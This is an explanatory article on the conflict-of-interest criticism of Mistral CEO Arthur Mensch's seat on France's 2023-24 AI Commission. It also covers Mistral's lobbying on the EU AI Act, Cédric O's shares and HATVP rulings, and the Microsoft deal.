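# Arthur Mensch's seat on France's AI Commission and the conflict-of-interest criticism

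## What was the AI Commission, and who sat on it?

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, sat on a 15-member commission that advised the French government on artificial intelligence from September 2023 to March 2024. Critics objected that he had a commercial interest in the advice, because Mistral was lobbying against parts of the European Union's AI Act during the same months.

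### Creation and mandate

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, promised an AI committee at a gathering of business leaders on 28 August 2023 and installed it on 19 September. Her office announced the installation in *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). The committee was first called the Comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative, after the kind of AI that produces text, images or sound. By the time it reported, in March 2024, it had the same members but a new name, the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (the Commission, from here on).

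The Commission's task was to adapt France's national AI strategy, which dated from 2018 and a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. Borne's office set three aims: to train more people, to invest in French innovation, and to define rules suited to different sectors. Members had six months to make concrete proposals. On the day of the launch, Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation and one of the two co-chairs, added industrial policy, in particular how France could make up for the much larger sums that the United States and China were investing. Public investment and regulation were therefore both on the agenda from the first day, and a young French company that builds AI models has a stake in both.

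The Commission advised the government but could not make decisions itself. The Ministère de la Culture (2023) described it as an interministerial committee of two co-chairs and 13 experts that would submit recommendations. The final report names a lead ministry for nearly all of its 25 recommendations, since only the government could carry them out. A proposal that suited Mistral would have needed support from Mensch's colleagues and then from ministers. A seat was still worth having, because the government had asked for the Commission's advice in order to rewrite a national strategy.

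### How the Commission worked

Anne Bouverot, the other co-chair, described how the Commission worked to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, two weeks after it gave its report to President Macron. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), she said there were 15 experts, assisted by 15 rapporteurs. They heard more than 600 people and consulted about 7,000 more through Agora, an online application. They met in plenary session every Friday at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris.

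The official English version of the report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), gives much the same figures in a short chapter on method. It reports 23 plenary sessions, consistent with weekly meetings over a little less than six months, and about 200 people or organisations that contacted the Commission unprompted. The government chose members and rapporteurs for their expertise and appointed them "in a personal capacity". This means Mensch did not sit as Mistral's delegate, but he remained its chief executive, and the terms of his appointment did not change what he stood to gain or lose.

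The chapter only briefly describes how the members reached agreement. They gave the report and its recommendations their "general approval", and the result represents a "majority consensus". The chapter records no votes or dissents and does not indicate who proposed what. An outsider cannot tell from it whether Mensch argued for a given recommendation, opposed it or stayed silent, which limits what both critics and defenders of his seat can show.

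### The 15 members

The table gives the members with the posts that Borne's office listed when it announced them.

| Member | Post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist, specialist in innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President, Conseil national du numérique (national digital council) |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google |
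| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor; adviser on copyright to the culture ministry |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Decathlon; co-chair of an OECD expert group on AI |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | "Expert in generative AI" |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral |
| Cédric O | Consultant; former secretary of state for digital affairs |
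| Isabelle Ryl | Director, PRAIRIE, a Paris AI research institute |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres, a trade union for managers |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

The report lists the same 15 members. The best-known critique of the Commission, however, lists 17 people in its annex. The campaign group Pause IA published this 96-page counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), in 2024. The two extra people are most likely the general rapporteurs, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, who led the team of rapporteurs but were not members. The report prints their names between those of the co-chairs and the other members.

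Pause IA also sorted the members by background, counting nine from industry, four from academia and two from civil society. Aghion, Bensamoun, Ryl and Varoquaux are the obvious academics, and Salis-Madinier and Tisné the obvious pair from civil society. Of the other nine, Barral, Boujemaa, Charlès, LeCun, Mensch and O had plainly commercial occupations. So did Julia, who was chief scientific officer at the carmaker Renault, though the announcement left out that post. Babinet and Bouverot both had business careers behind them, but their listed posts were at a government advisory council and a university. Industry therefore had nine of the 15 seats if one counts careers, but seven, just under half, if one counts current jobs.

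Mistral was fighting rules on foundation models, large AI models on which developers can build many different applications. Decathlon, which sells sports equipment, and Dassault Systèmes, which sells design software, had little to lose from those rules. But four of the 15 members worked for or advised companies that make foundation models: Barral at Google, LeCun at Meta, and both Mensch and O at Mistral. Mistral was by far the youngest and smallest of the three companies, and the only one with two people on the commission.

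The government's announcement presented O as a consultant and former minister, with no mention of Mistral. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026) records a hearing before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, said there that O had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through a consulting firm called Nopeunteo, and had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The advisory role overlapped with roughly five of the Commission's six months. O's dealings with the HATVP, the authority that checks former ministers' moves to private jobs, became a separate controversy.

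Mensch's position differed in that the announcement named him as Mistral's founder, so his interest was public from the start. Critics questioned whether someone with that interest should have had the seat, and on what conditions.

### Mensch and Mistral in 2023–24

Mistral was less than five months old when Borne installed the Commission. Mensch told the same parliamentary inquiry under oath that he founded the company on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and that about 15 people, most of them researchers, joined them in France and England (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's public affairs director, said at another hearing that two of the founders had worked at Meta and one at Google DeepMind (transcript published by the Ville de Paris, 2025); Mensch was the one from DeepMind.

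According to Mensch, Mistral's founders believed that a handful of companies were about to divide the market for generative AI among themselves. Mistral responded by publishing the trained parameters of its early models for free, so that anyone could run and modify them on their own machines. Models released this way are commonly called open-source. Mensch told the inquiry that this was a technique for displacing established players. Openness was a commercial strategy as well as a principle, and a company that pursues it gains when governments favour open models and loses when regulation makes them harder to release.

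Mistral became a serious company while the Commission was working. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, eight days after the Commission's launch at Matignon. In December, about halfway through the Commission's work, a funding round valued Mistral at about two billion dollars. Mensch told the inquiry in May 2026 that the company had 1,000 staff and a valuation of 12 billion euros, and that its customers included the state's own digital directorate and the public employment service. In 2023, however, Mistral had few products and a small team. Its interest in French policy was still large for its size, because a start-up with one line of business cannot spread the cost of an unfavourable rule the way Google or Meta can.

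The four members with ties to model developers also differed in what they wanted. Mistral aimed to take business from companies like Google and Meta. Meta and Mistral both published model parameters and favored openness, but only Mistral needed public support for a French competitor.

### Conflict of interest in French law

Article 2 of the French law of 11 October 2013 on transparency in public life defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which a public interest and a private interest interfere with each other in a way that could influence, or appear to influence, the independent, impartial and objective exercise of a function. The current text appears in the Région Île-de-France's *Guide de déport des élus* (2026), a guide for regional councillors on when to withdraw from a decision.

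The definition includes the words "ou à paraître influencer" ("or to appear to influence"), so an overlap of interests is enough if it could reasonably look like an influence. Nobody has to prove that an official gave slanted advice or was even tempted to. A conflict of interest is a situation rather than a misdeed, and the resulting duty is to prevent it or end it. A person can have a conflict of interest without committing the unlawful taking of interests (*prise illégale d'intérêts*), a separate criminal offence with its own article in the penal code.

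The legal definition of a conflict of interest has changed since Mensch sat on the Commission. In 2023 and 2024 it also covered clashes between two public interests, such as those of a mayor who sits on the board of another public body. *Amendement n° CL230* (Duplessy, Hervieu and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the words "publics ou" for that reason, and a law of 22 December 2025 then removed such cases from the definition. Two public interests can therefore no longer create a conflict of interest (HATVP, *Les obligations de déports des élus locaux après la loi portant statut*, 2026). The change doesn't affect Mensch, because a founder's interest in his own company is private, and both the old and new definitions cover private interests.

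It is less certain whether the 2013 law covered someone in Mensch's position. The law applies to ministers, local elected officials and people who carry out a public-service mission. A member of a temporary expert committee, appointed by the prime minister to inform government decisions, best fits the last category, but this is an interpretation, not a ruling. Even if the law did not strictly apply, its definition of a conflict of interest is the natural standard for assessing the charge, because critics made it in exactly those terms.

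### Were there rules for the members?

Neither the government's announcement nor the report's chapter on method mentions a declaration of interests, a recusal, or any rule requiring either. In a paragraph of that chapter headed "Independence", the French Artificial Intelligence Commission states that it set its own programme of work and reached its conclusions independently of the executive and legislative powers. The paragraph does not mention independence from private interests, which was the point at issue with Mensch.

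The chapter does describe one safeguard, plurality. Many experts with different views argued in open, adversarial sessions, which the Commission says contributed to the objectivity of its work. This has some merit, since a trade unionist, a copyright scholar and several public researchers took part and could object. But plurality works best when everyone knows what the others have at stake, and it does less for readers, who see only the finished text. It also protects less well on technical questions, where the people who understand the subject best may be the ones with a financial stake in it.

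These documents contain no declaration by Mensch to the Commission and no record of him withdrawing from a discussion. This does not show that he declared nothing, since the government may have collected declarations without publishing them. France's code on relations between the public and the administration also has general provisions on consultative bodies attached to the state, which may have applied to the Commission whether or not its report mentioned them.

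Recusal would have been awkward in any case. A regional councillor can leave the room during a vote on a grant to their own association, but the Commission was drafting a single strategy in which computing power, funding, data and open models depended on one another, and Mistral had an interest in most of it. Disclosure would have been simpler. When Mensch and O appeared before the parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, the deputy chairing it began by asking each of them to declare any public or private interest that might influence their statements.

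## What did critics say about Mensch's seat, and what was the answer?

Two campaign groups criticised Mensch by name for holding the seat, but only one accused him of a conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, mentioned the seat in March 2024. Later that year Pause IA, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, called Mensch's conflict "évident" (obvious) in its counter-report. Most of the public argument was about Cédric O, whose move from minister to Mistral was easier to follow.

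### Corporate Europe Observatory, March 2024

Shortly before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act on 13 March, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argued that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, together with the large American companies, had captured the making of the law. Its article mentioned Mensch's seat in part of one sentence, which said that O sat alongside him on a "controversial advisory committee" created by Borne. The article then discussed "O's conflict of interest", which it said French senators had criticised, but it did not accuse Mensch of having one.

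The group didn't explain the word "controversial". The only people it named as objecting to the membership were the senators, and their complaint was about O. It also listed Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes as members, although individuals held the seats.

The AI Commission handed over its report on the same day as the vote in Strasbourg, so Corporate Europe Observatory was objecting to Mensch's access and not to any recommendation. The group also criticized corporate access more generally, complaining that 78 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were, by its count, with corporate interests, and that critical and independent voices were missing. This complaint only partly fits the French body, which also had members from outside industry.

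Corporate Europe Observatory also attributed most of Mistral's influence to sources other than the advisory seat. It pointed to a dinner with President Macron at the Élysée, O's contacts in government, and a meeting with a senior European Commission official little more than two months after Mistral's creation. It treated the seat as a further, fairly minor sign of privileged access.

### Pause IA's counter-report

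Pause IA, which made the direct accusation, is the French branch of PauseAI, an international movement whose members believe that advanced AI could escape human control. It wrote the counter-report in response to the Commission's finished text. Its strong objections to that text gave it a motive to look for faults in the people behind it, which helps explain why it treated Mensch's opinions about AI as part of the case against him. The motive doesn't make the accusation wrong, since the main facts were public and anyone can check them.

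In its chapter on the membership, Pause IA said it counted only conflicts that existed while the Commission was at work, between September 2023 and March 2024. This rule is sensible because it excludes old jobs and later careers. For Mensch, Pause IA relied on four points of unequal strength: a chief executive's interest in light regulation, Mistral's lobbying, what Mensch told the French Senate, and Mistral's deal with Microsoft.

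**The interest in light regulation** is the strongest of the four, and Mensch has since supplied evidence for it himself. In the Assemblée nationale's record of his sworn hearing on 12 May 2026, he complained that European rules on personal data, copyright and AI pile up and cover much the same ground in different words. Mistral had five people working on compliance. He called this manageable for a company of Mistral's size but said it would frighten someone starting out. He argued that regulation favours big companies because it adds a cost that only solid companies can absorb.

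In 2023 Mistral was the small company in that argument, with 22 staff according to Corporate Europe Observatory. By Mensch's own reasoning, new rules threatened Mistral more while he sat on the Commission than they do now. That interest is clear without knowing what he said in the plenary sessions, and under the French definition the appearance of influence is enough for a conflict of interest. But the same objection would apply to any founder of a young AI company, because it concerns appointing such people at all and includes no allegation about how Mensch behaved.

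Pause IA also described Mensch's interest too narrowly. The EU was deciding the rules on foundation models, and a French advisory body could affect them only through the government's negotiating position. It could influence French public spending more directly. In 2026 Mensch told deputies that public contracts brought in about 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France. Mistral had little to sell to the state in September 2023, but if it hoped to do so later, it already had a stake in what the government decided to buy.

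Mistral was lobbying on the AI Act during the same months, so the government was hearing from the company as a lobbyist and from its chief executive as an adviser. The lobbying was legal, and Corporate Europe Observatory described O, not Mensch, as Mistral's main lobbyist. The lobbying matters less as proof that Mensch had an interest, which his job already established, than for judging how the government handled that interest. Officials who knew that Mistral was lobbying them had good reason to set terms before taking advice from its chief executive.

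In 2026, Mensch told deputies that when new rules appear, companies need lobbyists to get the rules applied in the way that suits them best, and that the Americans win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels. He meant this as an argument against adding rules, but it also fairly explains why critics dislike seeing a company's chief executive on an official commission.

Pause IA's objection to Mensch's statements to the Senate fails its own test, because all three dates given for the hearing fall outside the period Pause IA had set for itself. The Senate announced that its economic affairs committee would hear Mensch on Wednesday 22 May 2024, more than two months after the Commission had reported. Pause IA dated the hearing 14 June. The French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, which prints edited extracts in English, dates it 25 May, a Saturday. The Senate's date is the one to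 trust, since it hosted the hearing.

Mensch's answers to senators can still serve as evidence of his views while he was on the Commission, assuming he already held them then. According to the French Tech Journal, he answered their questions for 90 minutes. He presented Mistral's open models as an alternative to leaving "the keys to this technology" to the four companies that had captured most of the value of tech over 20 years. He also complained that the structure of French venture capital had forced Mistral to raise its early funding in the United States, and that French labour rules slowed recruitment.

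Some of that was a sales pitch and some was policy advice, and the two were hard to separate. But Mensch said it in public, as the head of Mistral, to politicians who knew who he was. An economist with no shares in any AI company could also believe that open models are good for competition and that French labour law is too rigid, so holding those views doesn't show that Mensch had a conflict of interest. If the views were mistaken, that is a reason to argue with them.

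Corporate Europe Observatory dates the announcement of Microsoft's deal with Mistral to February 2024 and gives the investment as €15 million, with Mistral's models to run on Microsoft's servers. The deal therefore came in the last weeks of the Commission's term. Unlike the other three grounds for criticism, it could not have been guessed from Mensch's job title in September. A declaration of interests made on the day of his appointment would not have covered it, so the Commission would have needed an updated one.

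How much the deal matters depends on when the talks began. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether it was already in preparation while the AI Act was being negotiated. If it was, it was also in preparation while Mensch was helping to write advice on how France should compete with American companies. Mensch told the senators that cloud providers were "both competitors and partners" of Mistral, a more complicated position than that of a national champion. Still, €15 million was small beside Mistral's valuation of about two billion dollars, so the deal gave Mensch an additional interest but hardly changed his main one.

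### The letter to President Biden

In the Commission's second month, Mensch signed a letter that raises a different doubt, about his judgement. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and within days a group of investors, founders and researchers wrote to him to warn against restricting open-source models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the letter and led Mistral's funding round in December.

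The signatories claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that developers can see every number inside a model but can't tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Publishing the parameters lets more people look at them but doesn't make them understandable. The claim was false, because researchers in 2023 could explain only small parts of what large models do. It also suited Mistral, whose strategy at the time was to release models to everyone, because there would be less reason to worry about such releases if outsiders could inspect a model and understand it.

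Other signatories later took the claim back. There is no public retraction or explanation from Mensch.

The letter deserves only some weight, because people often sign joint letters without checking each sentence, and Mensch may have cared only about the main point, that the order should not harm open models. But this was a technical claim in his own field, and he was advising a government on that field when he signed. A reader who knew about the letter would have had reason to check carefully anything the Commission wrote about the safety of open models. That concern would remain even if Mensch had owned no shares in Mistral, because it is about whether his advice on risk was reliable.

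By 2026 he was speaking more cautiously. He told deputies that Mistral tried to make its models follow instructions with as little bias as possible, but did not claim to have fully solved the problem. He also said that models raise a real safety issue once they carry out irreversible actions, such as running code or operating a supply chain. Mistral had a team working on this, and it gave customers tools to check that their applications did what they wanted. He did not withdraw the 2023 claim in these remarks, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models had stopped being opaque.

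### Bouverot's defence, and the case for model builders

Anne Bouverot, the Commission's co-chair, defended the presence of industry members in general, arguing that most AI innovation happens in private companies. Mensch has not publicly answered the charge about his own seat, and neither have Philippe Aghion or the government. They may have seen no need to respond, since so few people made the charge against Mensch himself.

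Bouverot had a point, because training a large language model in 2023 took knowledge that few people in France had, and much of it had never appeared in a textbook or journal. Mensch was building models while the Commission sat, and he knew first-hand what computing power cost, how hard it was to recruit researchers and where the money came from. The government wanted advice on all of these. The senators who invited him in May 2024 evidently thought his knowledge was useful too.

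Leaving Mensch out would also have been a problem, because without him and O, the only members with ties to a developer of foundation models would have been Joëlle Barral of Google and Yann LeCun of Meta, on a body meant to help France compete with the United States. The conflict-of-interest objection to Mensch applies to Barral and LeCun as well, and Pause IA did criticize the industry presence as a whole.

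But Bouverot's argument shows only that the Commission needed to hear from companies, not that their executives needed to be members. Critics proposed consulting people like Mensch as outside experts without giving them a vote. This would have been easy to arrange, because the Commission was already hearing hundreds of outsiders. Mensch could have explained the cost of computing power to the members and then left them to decide what to recommend.

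Since the Commission recorded no votes, the practical difference between a member and an outside expert would have been in the drafting. A member takes part in the weekly discussion, sees proposals develop and joins in approving the final text, whereas an outside expert only answers questions. The drawback of using outside experts is that a person who attends every Friday can correct a technical mistake before publication. The Commission could have recovered most of that benefit by sending draft passages to the companies for comment and publishing their responses. On balance, the critics' proposal looks better than what the government did, at least for people whose companies were lobbying on the same subject at the time.

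Asked about military uses of AI in 2026, Mensch described a similar division of labour. He said Mistral had a duty to advise the armed forces on how the technology worked and how reliable it was, but no legitimacy to tell them what to do with it, because that decision belonged to institutions with a democratic mandate. The Commission also only advised, as a defender of his seat could point out, but it did so as a public body, which gave its advice a standing that a supplier's explanation of its product doesn't have.

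### Mensch as a witness in 2026

On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to the parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, an example of the critics' alternative in practice. The official record contains no answer to the request that he declare his interests. The omission did little harm in this setting because Isabelle Rauch, who was chairing, had named his company when introducing him, and he then described its business at length.

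He then recommended several policies that would help Mistral. He wanted the state to concentrate its purchasing on AI, where he thought Europe was strong, instead of spreading subsidies around. He also wanted faster data-centre permits and reserved energy capacity, with European companies using the electricity. Some of this may well be good policy, but it was also what one would expect the head of a French AI company with its own data centres to ask for.

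The deputies could question Mensch about Mistral's interests. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what share of the company's revenue came from public contracts, which is how the 20 percent figure came out. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy whose constituency was getting a vast data centre project called Campus IA, asked about Mistral's part in it, and Mensch said the company had taken a very small stake. A reader of the transcript can therefore compare each recommendation with the interest behind it, which isn't possible with the Commission's proposals because they are unattributed.

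A hearing has weaknesses too. Mensch spoke for most of an hour and a half, and he gave figures on energy and investment too fast for the deputies to check on the spot. Other experts might have tested them better over six months of weekly argument. But the deputies, not Mensch, would write the inquiry's conclusions.

Nobody at the hearing asked Mensch about the Commission. The same inquiry heard Cédric O the next day, and the Assemblée nationale's record of that session does not mention the Commission either, although Chatelain pressed O on his move from government to Mistral. These omissions are weak evidence about whether the criticism was justified, since the inquiry had a different subject and two years had passed. But they suggest that Mensch's seat never became a lasting political issue in France, even among deputies who were ready to question Mistral's links to the state.

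## What did Mistral lobby for, and what was Cédric O accused of?

Mistral wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. The negotiations in Brussels reached their critical stage between September and December 2023, when Mensch and Cédric O both sat on France's AI Commission. O had been France's digital minister until May 2022 and now led Mistral's lobbying, so he drew most of the criticism.

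### The lobbying, from June to December 2023

The original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face hardly any. Foundation models fit this scheme badly because their developers can't know what customers will build with them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on those developers directly, and Corporate Europe Observatory says the large-scale lobbying began with that vote.

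At the end of the month, 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. O started the letter with the chair of Airbus's board and a partner in a venture capital fund. Mistral was two months old, and France's AI Commission did not exist yet. O had therefore taken a public side before Élisabeth Borne appointed him, and her office could easily have known.

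In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies at a summit on industrial cooperation. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called afterwards for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose models. Negotiations over the Act stalled on 10 November. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the three countries refused tighter rules on foundation models at that day's trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission. The Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, told a conference held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the law's chances that day at ten percent at most.

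About a week later, the three governments set out their position in a joint paper. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms". Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then have covered, for example, ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Voss replied that the Parliament could not accept this.

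The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators dropped most of the Parliament's binding duties, such as checks on fundamental rights, and kept transparency rules for general-purpose models. Heavier duties would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the group said GPT-4 was the only system above that threshold. By March 2024 Mensch had told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

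The result was more mixed than critics suggest when they quote that remark as proof that Mistral won. Mistral and the three governments had opposed binding rules on the models themselves, and the Act contains some, but the threshold spared Mistral the most expensive obligations. President Macron was still unhappy after the deal. On 11 December he told an audience in Toulouse that the legislation could harm Europe's competitiveness, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023).

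### Did Mistral change the French position?

Mistral's lobbying and access are documented, as is the match between what it wanted and what France asked for. The claim that the lobbying caused France's position is an inference. Corporate Europe Observatory makes this claim confidently, writing that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales".

Its most striking evidence is a tweet by Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, who was at the Élysée dinner with Mistral. He wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. This is a rare first-hand account of influence, but Polu spoke for Dust rather than Mistral, and the quoted words don't identify the announcement, which may have had nothing to do with the AI Act.

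The IAPP reported that France and Germany argued openly that the proposed rules would hurt homegrown companies such as Mistral. The French state had also invested in Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which took part in both of the company's 2023 funding rounds, according to the news site Electron Libre. The site complained that the bank kept the amounts secret. The French government wanted a national champion and owned a small stake in Mistral, so it would have needed little persuading to protect the company.

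Germany had its own reasons. Meyer pointed to its enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the government to regulate applications rather than models, and the joint paper used nearly the same wording.

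That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2021 draft already regulated AI by use, and people with no stake in Mistral also favoured that approach. O told deputies in 2026 that Luc Julia, another member of the Commission, often explained it by saying that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, objected that a hammer doesn't choose where it lands.

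Mistral's success probably made France more determined to resist the rules, and O's contacts probably helped the company to be heard. It is much less clear that France would have taken a different position without him.

### O's shares

O had a financial as well as a professional interest in Mistral. French press reports in December 2023 said he had paid 176 euros for shares by then worth about 23 million euros. The contrast made the story famous. The low price is not suspicious in itself, because founders normally buy their shares at face value when a company is created, before it has any business.

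The 23 million was the paper value of O's shares at Mistral's two-billion-dollar valuation, which implies a stake of a little over one percent. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and O would have received the money only if he found a buyer. Corporate Europe Observatory's statement that the shares had "reportedly earned him" this sum is therefore misleading.

However, unsold shares matter more than sold ones for a conflict of interest, because their owner can gain from a lenient law. O's wealth still depended on how Mistral did.

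In November 2023 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics "related to their former portfolio". Thierry Breton, the French member of the European Commission responsible for the AI Act, criticised the French campaigners who wanted to weaken the Act and singled out Mistral. He did so in a speech to start-ups and investors in Marseille late that month, according to *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a blog post by the technology company HyScaler. Breton was defending his own law, so he wasn't a neutral judge of its opponents.

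### The exchange in the Senate

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, questioned the government on 20 December 2023 under the title "Cédric O, member of the Artificial Intelligence Committee" (Sénat, 2023). She accused O of using his position to weaken the European rules and of acting as the best advocate for the American giants. She asked how a former minister who had gone to work for a company defending its own interests could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy. She did not mention Mensch.

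Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, answered that the HATVP was responsible for making sure former ministers had no conflicts of interest, and that everyone knew how rigorous it was. He also rejected the claim that private interests had dictated France's position, saying the government had listened to everyone concerned and followed only the general interest. He spent most of his speech on Europe's need to escape dependence on American technology.

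Morin-Desailly told him he was defending the indefensible. She said O had not declared Mistral to the HATVP, which had earlier opposed his joining the IT company Atos, and that the facts were serious enough to have worried Breton. She added that O, as a minister, had defended choosing Microsoft to run France's health data platform.

Barrot never answered the question about the seat. Citing the HATVP was also a weak argument, because the authority had examined O's plans as a consultant and had no role in choosing members of a government committee. If, as Morin-Desailly said, O had not referred Mistral to the authority, Barrot had no specific opinion on Mistral to rely on. Her least convincing claim was that O served American interests, since Mistral competed with American companies, though it did have American investors.

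### What the HATVP decided in 2022

Critics often describe the HATVP's ruling on O as a three-year ban on lobbying the government and on owning technology shares. The text is narrower. In the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority considered O's plan to set up a consulting company and found it "compatible with reservations". The main conditions were these:

| Subject | What O had to avoid | Until when |
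|---|---|---|
| Shares, work or advice | Companies he had supervised, contracted with or helped take decisions about as a minister, and companies closely tied to them | Three years after the official act |
| Services to, or lobbying of, ministries | The ministry for public accounts | 6 July 2023 |
| Services to, or lobbying of, ministries | The ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs | 20 May 2025 |
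| Lobbying of individuals | Ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, and certain former ministerial staff still in public posts | Three years after they stopped working together |

There was no general ban on technology shares. Mistral was founded eleven months after O left office, so he could not have supervised it or signed a contract with it as a minister. The HATVP applied the same reasoning to O's own consulting company, which also did not exist while he was a minister.

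The lobbying ban did not mention the institutions in Brussels. On its wording, it also did not cover Macron, because the president is not a member of the government in French constitutional law. It did cover the economy ministry and Bruno Le Maire, its minister throughout, so O broke the conditions if he lobbied either of them for Mistral in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory says he had an outsized influence on the French position, but it doesn't identify a meeting with anyone the ban covered, and there is no public finding that he broke the rules.

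The HATVP's conditions also left a gap because they applied to O's private activity and did not forbid him from joining the Commission, which was a public role. O was not allowed to lobby Borne for Mistral because they had been ministers together, yet she appointed him to a body that would advise her on AI. This gave him a legitimate way to put his views to her.

Whether O had to tell the HATVP about Mistral is less clear than Morin-Desailly implied. The authority only "suggests" in one paragraph that he consult it before taking a digital company as a client or buying a stake in one, but in the next it requires a new request for any new professional activity within three years of his leaving office. O held his shares and advised Mistral through his consulting company, which the HATVP had already approved as an activity, so he could argue that only the suggestion applied. But co-founding a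 company is more than taking on a client. O's argument fits the text slightly better, but it would still mean that he ignored explicit advice in the kind of case it was meant for.

Cédric O knew the procedure. On 10 October 2023, three weeks after the Commission's launch, he asked whether he could join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, and the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed it with limits on lobbying. The authority answered another request from him on the same day, in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023). A paid board seat clearly fell outside the consulting business, which may explain why he asked about Artefact and not about Mistral. But since he was already submitting requests, he could have asked about Mistral with little extra effort, and a clear answer would have protected him.

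### The Microsoft deal

Mistral's 15-million-euro deal with Microsoft in February 2024 made critics doubt that it had ever been a European alternative. Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the AI Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, to investigate whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. The European Commission separately said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

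MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law, which settles Bertuzzi's question about the timing of the deal. People who heard Mistral argue for European independence that autumn would have wanted to know about the negotiations.

The overlap doesn't prove that Mistral was working for Microsoft. Both companies wanted light rules on models, and Microsoft could lobby less once Mistral was arguing for them, even without an agreement between the two. The outcome also fits the theory poorly. The exemption that France, Germany and Italy proposed in November would have helped both companies, but the December deal put its heaviest duties on GPT-4, made by Microsoft's main partner OpenAI, and spared Mistral.

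Barrot had told the Senate two months earlier that private interests did not set France's position, and O has since said that his own views never changed. Neither directly addressed the talks with Microsoft. There is no public finding that Mistral acted as a front, and a shared interest explains the known facts well enough.

### The argument in 2026

O's case came up in parliament again on 18 February 2026, when a committee of deputies questioned Jean Maïa, whom Macron had nominated for a further term as president of the HATVP. Philippe Latombe, the deputy responsible for examining the nomination, said that some of the authority's decisions had seemed too permissive. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), he gave the example of a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions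 for it. He didn't name O, but the description fits nobody else.

Maïa replied that the HATVP forbids fewer than 10 percent of the moves it examines and allows 75 percent with conditions. He said the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce those conditions, and that a recently adopted inspection plan was meant to improve its enforcement. The authority had also set up a small team to search public sources for signs of breaches. He declined to say whether the law was too lenient, but he had begun a review, due that spring, of the twelve years of legislation behind the HATVP's powers.

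This was close to an admission that the authority had been imposing conditions it could not properly check. The authority did not become stricter with O after the Senate exchange and the publicity about his shares. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) allowed him to join the board of the digital company Solocal on practically the same terms as for Artefact.

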